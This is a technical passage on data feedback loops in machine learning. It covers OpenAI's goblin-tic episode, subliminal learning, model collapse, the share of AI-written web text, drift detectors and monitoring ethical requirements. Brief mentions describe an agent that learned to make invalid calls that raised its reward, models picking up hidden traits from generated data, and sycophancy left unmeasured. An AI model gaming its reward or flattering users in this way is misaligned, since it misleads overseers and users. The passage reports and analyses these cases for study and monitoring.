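Text that a model generates can directly become training examples. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

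With GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase in goblin mentions, concentrated among people who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. Part of the difference comes from the setting's instructions, which included being playful with language.

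OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal stood out because it favoured the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The company had designed this reward to encourage the Nerdy style, so it differs from a reward based on user ratings.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions of goblins increased during training with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. In an invented example, mentions might rise from 10 to 50 per 1,000 Nerdy answers and from 1 to 5 per 10,000 ordinary ones. The second increase is much smaller in absolute terms, but it affects far more users.

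Developers can reuse outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the text it is given. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did when GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses are excluded. OpenAI also instructed Codex, its coding agent, not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely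 and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

OpenAI measured the word counts, the reward's bias and the parallel rise, but inferred the explanation that connects them. Its account doesn't describe a model trained without the Nerdy reward, or on filtered data with everything else unchanged. The reward is a very plausible cause because the comparison held the task fixed, though the 76.2% is a share of datasets and doesn't show how large the advantage was. OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from Nerdy training, but some other change that affected all answers could also have produced a parallel rise.

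It is less certain how much the fine-tuning data contributed. The data contained goblins, so the material for a feedback loop existed, but GPT-5.5 could have picked up the habit from those examples, from the reward or from both. A controlled experiment on a small model could help separate such causes. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a suitable dataset, built by giving a 4-billion-parameter model a nerdy persona, telling it to mention goblins and keeping the answers that did.

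Filtering out the words may not remove every trait that generated text can carry. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes research on "subliminal learning", in which a model that preferred owls generated data unrelated to owls, and a second model trained on those data also came to prefer owls. The effect appeared only when both models derived from the same original model, which is common when a company uses one version of a model to help train the next.

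### Model collapse

Goblins became more common as the models learned from their own outputs, but other things can become rarer. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which data generated by one generation of models pollute the training set of the next. Early on, the model loses information about rare cases (the tails of the distribution). Later, its outputs barely resemble the original data and often vary much less.

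Models trained on earlier models' outputs lose rare content mainly because every sample is finite. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 documents use a certain regional expression, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 documents for its successor. The chance that none of them contains the expression is about 13.5%. If that happens, a successor trained only on those documents cannot learn it, and neither can later generations trained the same way. Errors can also build up because models are too simple to represent the data or because training is imperfect.

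The same thing happens to a normal distribution, the bell curve, whose variance measures how spread out it is. Draw 100 numbers from such a curve, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and so on. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate measures the spread around the sample's own average, which lies closer to the numbers than the true average does. With n numbers, the expected variance therefore shrinks by a factor of (n − 1)/n, a bias that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, also derive. For n = 100 the loss is 1% per generation. After 100 generations the remaining share is

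0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

or about 37% of the original variance.

Correcting the estimate for this bias doesn't prevent the collapse. Shumailov and colleagues used the corrected version, in which the expected variance stays constant, and proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. Repeatedly multiplying a number by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chances, shows how both can be true. The average factor is 1, but multiplying once by each leaves 0.75 of the original. Most sequences shrink towards zero, while a few very large ones keep the average constant.

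Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned it on the original articles, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on real articles worsened by 20 to 28 points, from 34. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some passages that the first model would never have produced. They generated the text with beam search, which favours likely wording and so may have contributed to the loss of variety.

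### Whether keeping real data is enough

In the harshest of these experiments, each generation's text replaces all the earlier training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that data on the web are more likely to accumulate. They trained a series of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it.

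Accumulation also produces larger datasets, which could have explained the benefit. The team checked this by letting the purely synthetic dataset grow at the same rate, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, not of human writing in particular. The result was less clear for one type of image model. Its error still rose slowly with accumulation, and its generated faces seemed to lose details such as glasses.

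The paper's analysis of a simple linear model shows why accumulation helps. If data are replaced, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the i-th generation's data make up only 1/i of the collection, and their contribution to the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/i². The total error therefore stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

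Some of the dispute since then has been over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered it evidence against collapse because the error had stopped increasing. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most widely publicised disaster scenarios depend on unrealistic assumptions, especially the deletion of all earlier data. Their paper shares authors with the Gerstgrasser paper, so it is not an independent assessment of the earlier results. Schaeffer and colleagues still take the loss of rare data seriously, and note that it could harm marginalised groups most.

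Other researchers are more worried. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. Xie and Hu's August 2026 review says that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) takes a middle position, that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. Definitions of collapse also differ. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model could collapse without getting worse from one generation to the next.

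Turgeman and Tirer's paper, from November 2026, studies a situation closer to web crawling. Each new batch of data is a mixture of real and generated samples, and the developer cannot tell them apart. For a normal distribution, their results and those of Shumailov and colleagues give three quite different outcomes:

| Training data for each generation | What happens to the fitted curve |
|---|---|
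| Only the previous model's output | The variance goes to zero and the mean wanders without limit |
| All earlier data plus the latest model's output | The expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its initial value |
| All earlier data plus a mixture with a fixed share of new real data | The curve converges to the true one |

Any fixed share of new real data, however small, is enough for convergence, and the share can even decline over time if it does so slowly enough. But convergence may be very slow. If less than half of each batch is generated, the estimated mean improves about as fast as it would with real data alone. Above one half, it improves more slowly. In this set-up with equal batches, the squared error after t rounds then falls roughly in proportion to t^(−2(1 − α)), where α is the generated share. At 90%, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as many rounds,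 compared with twice as many for real data alone. An experiment that repeatedly trained an image model on small photographs gave results that fit the theory.

The theory models data as a bell curve, so it offers little evidence about how a large language model would treat regional expressions. Still, it suggests that future models are unlikely to fail outright as long as developers keep their old data and continue to collect human writing. It is less reassuring about rare material, because a small loss there may hardly affect the average error.

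### How much of the web is AI-written

Estimates of how much of the web is AI-generated depend on how it is counted. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran English-language pages from Common Crawl through an AI detector for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study published on 20 August. Of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. In samples from 2026, the share was about 9% on .com sites, 5% on .org sites and 1% on .edu and .gov sites.

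Many of the pages in a crawl are older than ChatGPT. Among July's pages with a publication date after its release, the detector flagged 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center warns in its methodology that these are not a random subset. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so it produces some false positives. But *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar figure using the Internet Archive, classifying about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

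Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found a much higher figure for the web as a whole, 24% of pages in August 2026. They analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages, excluded those with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and adjusted for the detectors' mistakes, including AI text they missed. Their broader coverage of languages cannot explain the gap, because they found AI text to be more common in English than in other languages. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

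All these figures are below one half, the point at which learning slows in Turgeman and Tirer's model. But they are shares of pages, and a developer's training mix can differ greatly from a random crawl. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 11.6% of pages from the web's most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% of pages from the least connected ones, such as those of small businesses. If more of the central sites barred crawlers, the AI-written share of the pages still open to crawling would rise.

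Dolezal and colleagues found evidence that as AI text spreads on the web, pages become more alike in meaning and more positive in tone. They did not find a significant fall in factual accuracy or in variety of style. They studied published text and did not train models on it to see whether the models pick up the same traits.

A developer could try to filter out AI text, but the filter would also change the data. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only about 15% of the AI text in a non-English benchmark, so they used it only on English pages. If a developer applied it to a whole crawl, most AI text in other languages would stay in the training set.

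## Detecting changes in the collected data

Collection drift rarely produces an error message, so teams have to check for it. The checks range from rules about a single field to comparisons of whole datasets. Most monitor a model's inputs or errors, but several of the most important changes leave both looking normal.

### Fields, ranges and missing values

Data validation checks records against written rules. A rule might require that a field exists, that an age lies between 0 and 120, or that no more than 2% of values are missing. The check needs no labels, and a failure shows which field is at fault. A rule that the heart-rate column must not stay empty for a day would have detected the Boston hospital's change of record system at once.

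Rules can also cover whole files and a model's outputs. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations. One team expected its model to give a positive answer in about 5% of cases and would treat a jump to 20% as a clear sign of trouble. The same team took some months to discover that one of its filters had excluded a quarter of its data. Comparing row counts before and after the filter would have shown the loss on the first day.

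Limits on rates have to allow for chance. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (Ackerman, Barash and colleagues, 2022) describes a support chatbot that passes 5% of calls to staff on average and is unlikely to pass more than 10%. The probability of exceeding 10% depends on the number of calls. The chatbot would do so by chance in about 8% of batches of 20 calls, but practically never in batches of 1,000.

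Rules miss faults that keep values within the permitted range. If a clinic accepts weights from 20 to 300 and its weight field switches from kilograms to pounds, most adults' records will still pass.

### One variable at a time

A two-sample test would detect the switch to pounds. It compares a sample of old values with a sample of new ones and calculates how often a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise if both came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the difference as the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative curves, which give the share of values below each point. If 90% of the old weights were below 100 and only 5% of the new ones are, the gap at 100 is 0.85.

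Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether the customers they score still resemble those on whom they built the model. An analyst sorts the cases into groups and compares each group's old share, p, with its new share, q:

PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q / p)

Suppose a support assistant's messages used to be 50% about bookings, 30% about payments and 20% about refunds, and are now 35%, 30% and 35%. Then

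PSI = (−0.15) · ln(0.35/0.50) + 0 + 0.15 · ln(0.35/0.20) ≈ 0.054 + 0.084 ≈ 0.14

By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and anything higher a substantial one. The change here counts as small, although the share of refund messages has nearly doubled. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different measure, which divides each group's change by its standard deviation and averages the results. On the same messages it gives 0.225, well above the 0.1 the paper suggests as practically significant. Neither number measures whether the model's answers have got worse.

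The index also has the technical weakness of being infinite if a group is empty in either sample. An infinite value is reasonable when a category has vanished from the data, but a small batch can lack a rare category by chance.

More basically, these measures cannot separate world drift from collection drift. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. In their example, a new lender enters the market and looks up everyone's credit history for marketing, which adds one enquiry to every record. The distribution of enquiries shifts, but the customers are no riskier. The paper does not pursue such cases and advises the business to investigate the reason for any shift.

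### Many variables together

Some faults change the relationship between variables without changing the distribution of each one. Suppose half of a company's messages are in English, and half arrive by live chat and the rest by email, with language unrelated to channel. A software update then fills in the language field based on the channel, labeling every chat as English and every email as another language. Half the records are still labeled "English" and half are still labeled "chat", so no check of a single variable will detect the fault.

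Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can find it. The method uses a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two cases are, and compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the samples:

MMD² = mean k(old, old) + mean k(new, new) − 2 · mean k(old, new)

If the two distributions are the same, the terms cancel. In the language example, let k be 1 when two messages agree on both fields and 0 otherwise. Two old messages agree a quarter of the time, two new ones half the time, and an old and a new one a quarter of the time. MMD² is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25. To judge whether a value is larger than chance would produce, the software repeatedly shuffles the old and new cases together and recalculates MMD².

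Engineers can also train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If it does no better than guessing on cases it has not seen, it can't detect a difference between the samples. In the example, a classifier that answers "new" whenever the two fields match in the faulty way would be right about all the new messages and half the old ones, or 75% overall. Engineers can then check which fields the classifier relied on, whereas MMD gives only a single number.

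These methods are more general, but they can be worse at finding simple changes. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated daily monitoring of a census dataset with 14 variables and shifted people's ages by 5 to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which examined each variable separately, raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift, compared with at most 46% for a classifier. MMD with default settings detected almost nothing, probably because a shift in one variable barely changes the distance between cases when the other 13 stay the same. Singh's classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up a separate contribution from each variable, so it would also have missed the language fault.

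For text and images, teams usually run these comparisons on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model calculates from each item. Upgrading that model can change every number even if the items stay the same.

### Errors over time

A team that has correct answers can monitor the model's errors directly. The software records each error as 1 and each correct prediction as 0, then looks for a change in the average. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN (adaptive windowing), a well-known method that keeps a window of recent results. After each new result, ADWIN tries the possible ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part (*Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing*). If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it reports drift, drops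 the oldest results and checks again. The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change, so nobody has to choose its length in advance.

For parts of n₀ and n₁ cases, with n = n₀ + n₁, the basic threshold is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where m = n₀n₁ / (n₀ + n₁)

and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at any one step. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 16%, a difference of 0.06, and δ is 0.05. With 500 cases in each part, m is 250 and the threshold is about 0.15, so ADWIN does not flag the rise. The threshold falls to 0.06 only with roughly 3,700 cases in each part. A long history helps, since with 100,000 older cases about 2,200 new ones would be enough.

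The basic threshold is so cautious because it must hold for any values between 0 and 1. A tighter version uses the variance σ² of the results in the window:

ε = √( (2/m) · σ² · ln(2n/δ) ) + (2/(3m)) · ln(2n/δ)

With 13% errors overall, σ² is about 0.113. The threshold for 500 cases per part is then about 0.126, and detecting the same rise takes about 2,000 cases in each part. However, the guarantee becomes approximate. The rise would be significant in a conventional test of the two groups of 500, with a p-value of about 0.005, but that test assumes that the team looks only once.

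All of this requires labels, which often arrive late. The banks that Du Pisanie and colleagues describe typically define a default as three missed payments within 12 months, so they cannot fully check a year's predictions until the year is over. Staff who label 100 messages a week for an assistant would need about 20 weeks after the change to collect 2,000 cases.

Some labels never arrive because the system's own decisions prevent them, as when a lender refuses an applicant. Two of the teams in Leest and colleagues' focus groups left a small share of cases untreated to see what would happen without the model. Others could not, because of regulation or the consequences of mistakes. A team without labels can monitor the model's confidence scores or how often it disagrees with a second model. But these measures are unreliable if the right answer to a given input has changed, since both models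 may keep giving the old answer with high confidence.

An error monitor also treats the labels as correct, so it can mistake a new labelling guide for a decline in the model.

### How well detectors perform

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point, and did this 50 times for each kind of change. An alarm counted as correct only if it came within a set number of cases after the change, from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset.

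All four kinds of change have counterparts in data collection. The table gives the average F1 score for sudden changes. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of changes found), and is 1 if both are perfect. ABCD(X) monitors only the inputs, while ADWIN and SEED monitor the model's errors.

| Change introduced | Possible cause in a pipeline | ABCD(X) | ADWIN | SEED |
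|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input columns in a new order | A faulty export | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| One class given another class's label | A new labelling guide | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Some cases of one class dropped | A filter that depends on the label | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Cases above one variable's median dropped | A sensor limit or a new filter | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

ABCD(X) could not have detected the swapped labels, because the inputs stayed the same. Its failure in the last row is more surprising, since half the range of a variable had disappeared. It probably failed because it learns to compress and reconstruct the inputs and detects drift from a change in the reconstruction error. The remaining cases were similar to ones it had already learned from, so it could still reconstruct them. PSI, a much simpler measure, would have been infinite, because the groups above the median were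 empty.

The error-based detectors detected every kind of change some of the time, but none did so reliably. One, called GMA, found almost all the changes, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct. Gradual changes were harder for most detectors to find. In the tests, every label arrived immediately. Labels arrive later in most real systems, so error-based detectors would be slower there.

In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) compared ten detectors on 16 data streams and found that none was best overall. ADWIN ranked highest for the share of changes found and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley, which adds up deviations from the average error, raised fewer false alarms but was slower. Iovine and colleagues describe its overall scores as competitive, but Cerqueira and colleagues ranked it near the bottom even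 after tuning. The two benchmarks used different settings and scoring rules.

A detector's results also depend on the model whose errors it monitors. On one stream, a detector called DDM averaged 238,456 cases between false alarms with a simple probabilistic model and 1,408 with a decision tree. In Cerqueira and colleagues' tests on electricity data, ADWIN's F1 score for swapped labels ranged from 0.19 to 0.68 across five models. A published ranking is therefore a weak guide to choosing a detector for another system. Inserting known changes into a copy of that system's data is a better test.

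To compare detectors more fairly, *What Changed?* tried to adjust each one so that it raised no false alarms on unchanged data. DDM could not meet this standard at any setting tried. Page–Hinkley met it only with a threshold that made it miss every change in one test stream, where ADWIN missed 60% of them. All the error-based detectors that met the standard also raised an alarm when only the mix of inputs changed. Retraining would have been the wrong remedy in that case, although such alarms usually imply that it is needed.

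There is much less evidence from working systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry publications and classed only 13% as evaluations in industry. More than half relied on laboratory experiments or similar tests, and almost a quarter proposed a solution without evaluating it. The review excluded large language models, so little of it applies to systems that learn from chat ratings.

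### False alarms and unreliable baselines

With enough data, a statistical test will flag differences too small to matter. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, half of a bank's customers were men when it built its scorecard, and 50.5% are men in a later sample of 100,000. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so it rejects the hypothesis that the share of men hasn't changed. But the population stability index (PSI), which measures the size of the change, is only 0.0001.

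The PSI has the opposite problem, because it raises false alarms when samples are small. If nothing has changed, its average value for a batch of n cases in k groups, compared with a very large baseline, is about (k − 1)/n. With ten groups and 50 cases, that is 0.18, close to the alarm threshold of 0.2 that Singh used. In Singh's simulation without drift, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on 1.6 days on average with batches of 200. With batches of 300 or more, false alarms practically disappeared.

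Repeated testing adds false alarms. A team that tests 14 independent variables a day at the 5% level has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm each day, and should expect 21 over 30 days. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Dividing it by all 420 tests would keep the chance of any false alarm in those 30 days below 5%, but the smallest shift the team could detect in an average would roughly double.

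Singh reports that this correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results show identical counts with and without it. The counts are also oddly low, since even one uncorrected test a day should produce about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged at most 0.4. The software may have already applied a correction. Singh's figures for the PSI are more convincing because batch size had such a large effect.

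Any threshold for detecting change involves a trade-off between false alarms and slower detection, which *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) formalizes. Some newer tests remain valid no matter how often a team checks the results. *What Changed?* reports that one of these tests raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes.

An alarm can also be statistically correct and still need no response. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, describes a shop whose records show a sudden drop in page visits from younger users. Three different causes could produce the same statistical alert. If the cause is a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, the drop is harmless and will pass. If a rival's sale has changed how younger people shop, the model needs retraining. If a change in the data format has corrupted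 the records, the team needs to repair the pipeline.

Engineers who receive too many such alerts begin to ignore them. One team in the focus groups reduced the number by responding only when several signals changed together, such as the rate of missing values and the distribution of predictions. This makes sense for faults that spread through a system, but the team could miss a fault that affects only one signal. Naveed and colleagues found that only one of the 136 publications named preventing alert fatigue as a goal.

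The choice of baseline affects which changes a team can see. Suppose the share of refund messages rises by one percentage point a week, from 50% to 80% over 30 weeks. The PSI between consecutive weeks stays below 0.001, but measured against the first week it reaches 0.42. A fixed baseline catches slow drift, but it becomes outdated and keeps triggering alarms about changes the team has already accepted. Using both a fixed baseline and the previous week limits both problems.

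Resetting the baseline is also risky. The monitor in *What Changed?* adopts the new data as its baseline after an alarm. If a fault caused the alarm and nobody has repaired it, the faulty data become the baseline, and the eventual repair will look like drift.

### Monitoring the collection process

Comparing inputs cannot reveal a change that happens after they arrive. Customers may send the same messages while the company changes which conversations it keeps, how annotators judge them or how much each score counts. To detect such changes, a team has to measure the steps of the pipeline directly. The table applies such measures to invented cases from a support assistant, where the incoming messages are the same before and after each change.

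| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipeline starts to discard conversations in which the customer wrote only once | Share of conversations discarded | 2% | 32% |
| A new guide makes annotators escalate more messages | Share of old messages that get a different label | 0% | 20% |
| A redesigned button attracts more satisfied users | Share of conversations rated | 10% | 15% |
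| The weight on user ratings rises from 20% to 40% | Lead of a candid reply over a flattering one in total reward | +0.08 | −0.04 |

Discard rates should be broken down by reason and by type of case. Many customers who write only once have probably got what they needed, so the new rule would disproportionately remove successful conversations. The discard rate can also change even if the rule stays the same, as it would have done at Cursor when its agent learned to make invalid calls. The average reward can rise in such a case, so an unexplained improvement can be a sign of collection drift. Iovine and colleagues argue that improvements should not trigger alarms, which makes sense for detecting a model's decline but could miss this kind of drift.

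To check for annotation drift, a team can regularly slip old cases into annotators' work and compare the new labels with the old. Real annotators are less consistent than those in the table. In the earlier study that repeated 80 examples, the two annotators changed about a fifth of their labels, so agreement of 80% may be normal. The direction of the changes is more informative than the agreement rate. If 40 of 200 repeated messages get a new label through ordinary inconsistency, about 20 should move each way. If nearly all of them move from "don't escalate" to "escalate", the standard has shifted. The repeated set needs to include borderline cases, because a new guide may not change how annotators label the obvious ones.

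Response rates are easy to calculate but can stay the same when the mix of users who respond changes. With the old rating button, 40 of the 100 ratings were positive. If 10% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users responded after a redesign, the company would still receive 100 ratings, but 80 would be positive. The team could compare users who rate with those who don't on something it records for everyone, such as whether they wrote again the next day. It could also ask a small random sample of users for their opinion, although some will not answer.

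A change to a reward weight may leave no trace in the data, since the messages, replies and individual scores can all stay the same. The reliable way to detect it is to keep a record of the weight. A team can also keep a fixed set of reply pairs, score them under each version of the reward and count how many pairs change order. In the table's example, the flattering reply moves ahead of the candid one before any retraining.

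The same kind of record is useful for filters, labelling guides, annotator pools and rating-button designs. If each training example is tagged with the versions used to produce it, the team can see whether a shift began with a particular version. Such records also help to interpret changes in the inputs. When Wong and colleagues found more sepsis alerts during the pandemic, a log of how often wards charted each vital sign could have shown whether record-keeping had changed as well as the patients.

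Current practice falls well short of this. The metrics that Naveed and colleagues catalogue include missing values and invalid formats, but not response rates or agreement between annotators, and only three of the 136 publications track a version as a measure of data quality. In Leest and colleagues' focus groups, one practitioner said the team recorded configuration versions, but "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with a sudden shift in the data. Marking each version change on the charts engineers already watch would be an easy improvement.

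## Monitoring behaviour against ethical requirements

Teams have to measure a system's behaviour as well as drift, because a drift detector may raise an alarm when the system still treats people well, or fail to raise one when it starts to treat some of them badly. To measure behaviour, they need an ethical requirement, meaning a stated condition on the system's conduct, and a way to check that the system keeps meeting it. A written rule is not enough without such a check. OpenAI's published rules discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, but no release test measured it.

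### From a principle to a monitor

In *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at one research institute. They found that projects either omitted ethical requirements or stated them as broad aims that nobody could verify. Risk assessment was usually a "done-once-and-forget" exercise at one stage of development, which is a poor fit for a system that keeps learning. Most interviewees worked on research projects, so commercial teams may work differently.

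One interviewee's team did have a testable privacy requirement. They had to make sure "there was not a single frame with a person in it", so they could test for privacy by counting the frames that showed people. The team checked their data by hand. Lu and colleagues suggest that software for detecting people could do this instead, and a team could then repeat the check on every new batch.

A working monitor needs a requirement, a measurable quantity, a baseline, a threshold, a frequency and a person who must act. Here is how a company might fill these in for a support assistant.

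| | Fairness | Honesty | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The assistant helps people equally well in their first or second language | It tells customers when a booking has failed | It never reveals one customer's details to another |
| Quantity | Difference in the share of sampled cases it handles correctly | Share of failed bookings that it reports as successful | Replies in a daily sample that contain another customer's details |
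| Baseline | 1 point | 0.2% | 0 |
| Threshold | 5 points | 0.5% | 1 reply |
| Frequency | Monthly | Weekly and before each release | Daily |
| Who must act | Head of support, who can order a rollback | Release manager, who can block an update | Privacy officer, who can switch the assistant off |

Each entry involves a judgement. The honesty threshold allows one false report in every 200 failed bookings, and someone has to justify that number. To check the fairness row, the company must know which customers are writing in a second language, but it may not record this and may have no right to ask.

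A baseline also applies only to the people it was measured on. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the figure rose to 136 because the hospital had begun applying the model to a much broader population. Among the kinds of patients it had scored from the start, the figure was only 22, so monitoring only the overall figure would have made the model appear to have deteriorated sharply.

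The same paper lists as an open question whether and when a change in fairness should make a hospital pause a tool. The licence for a commercial model may not allow the hospital to adjust it, so a person who notices a widening gap may only be able to switch the tool off or write to the vendor.

### How small a gap a monitor can see

Suppose the assistant handles 80% of cases correctly in both groups, and the team checks 200 cases a month from second-language customers and 2,000 from everyone else. Chance alone will produce some difference between the two groups. The 95% margin on the gap is

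1.96 · √( 0.8 · 0.2 / 200 + 0.8 · 0.2 / 2,000 ) ≈ 0.058

or about 6 percentage points. If the assistant really does serve second-language customers 5 points worse, the measured gap will fall inside that margin in more than half of all months, and the team will have no statistical grounds for concern.

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Checking 20,000 cases from the larger group instead of 2,000 would reduce the margin only from 5.8 points to 5.6. Splitting the smaller group's 200 cases into two equal age groups would widen the margin to 8 points for each half, so people who belong to two minorities at once are the hardest to protect this way. Pooling three months of data reduces the margin to 3.4 points, but the team learns of the problem up to three months late. A company that updates its model every five hours could go through more than 400 versions in that time.

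Another remedy is to carry evidence forward from month to month. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) contrasts two designs. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates its bias measures for each window of live data and raises an alert when the window's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. With a measured gap of 5 points and a margin of 6, the interval runs from −1 to 11. This overlaps an allowed range of −3 to 3, so a rule that requires the whole interval to be outside the range would not raise an alert in any month. The paper's own monitor uses CUSUM (cumulative sum), which adds up small excesses across windows. If the team allows 3 points, a steady gap of 5 adds 2 points to the total each month, and an alarm that requires a total above 8 goes off in the fifth month. Chance would make the alarm slightly earlier or later.

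Tools for monitoring deployed systems against ethical requirements are still unusual. A well-known 2017 checklist for judging whether a machine-learning system is ready for production has 28 tests, one of which covers inclusion before release. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, none of the checklist's seven tests for monitoring after release covers fairness. Two popular open-source fairness toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, evaluate a model at a single point in time.

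### Ten years of surgical risk scores

The best evidence on how fairness changes after release comes from Davis and colleagues, whose study of emerging algorithmic bias covers 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They used data from 2013 to train random forests to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models did not receive patients' race. The researchers then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing women with men and Black patients with White patients.

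They also ran a second version of each model, which they updated when it drifted. ADWIN monitored calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual rates, for all patients together. After an alarm, they used a statistical procedure to choose between leaving the model alone and applying one of three kinds of recalibration. Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks but does not retrain the forest that produces them. The mortality model was recalibrated twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

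Even at the start, which group seemed worse off depended on the measure. To calculate accuracy, the researchers counted a patient as high-risk if the predicted risk was above a set cut-off. All three models were more accurate for women, by 9 to 12.5 percentage points. But among patients who developed pneumonia, the share the model had flagged was 18 points lower for women than for men. For readmission the difference was 14 points. Complications are uncommon, so accuracy mostly reflects how often a model correctly gives a low risk to patients who recover well. Women also had fewer complications, and some difference is unavoidable when one cut-off applies to groups with different complication rates.

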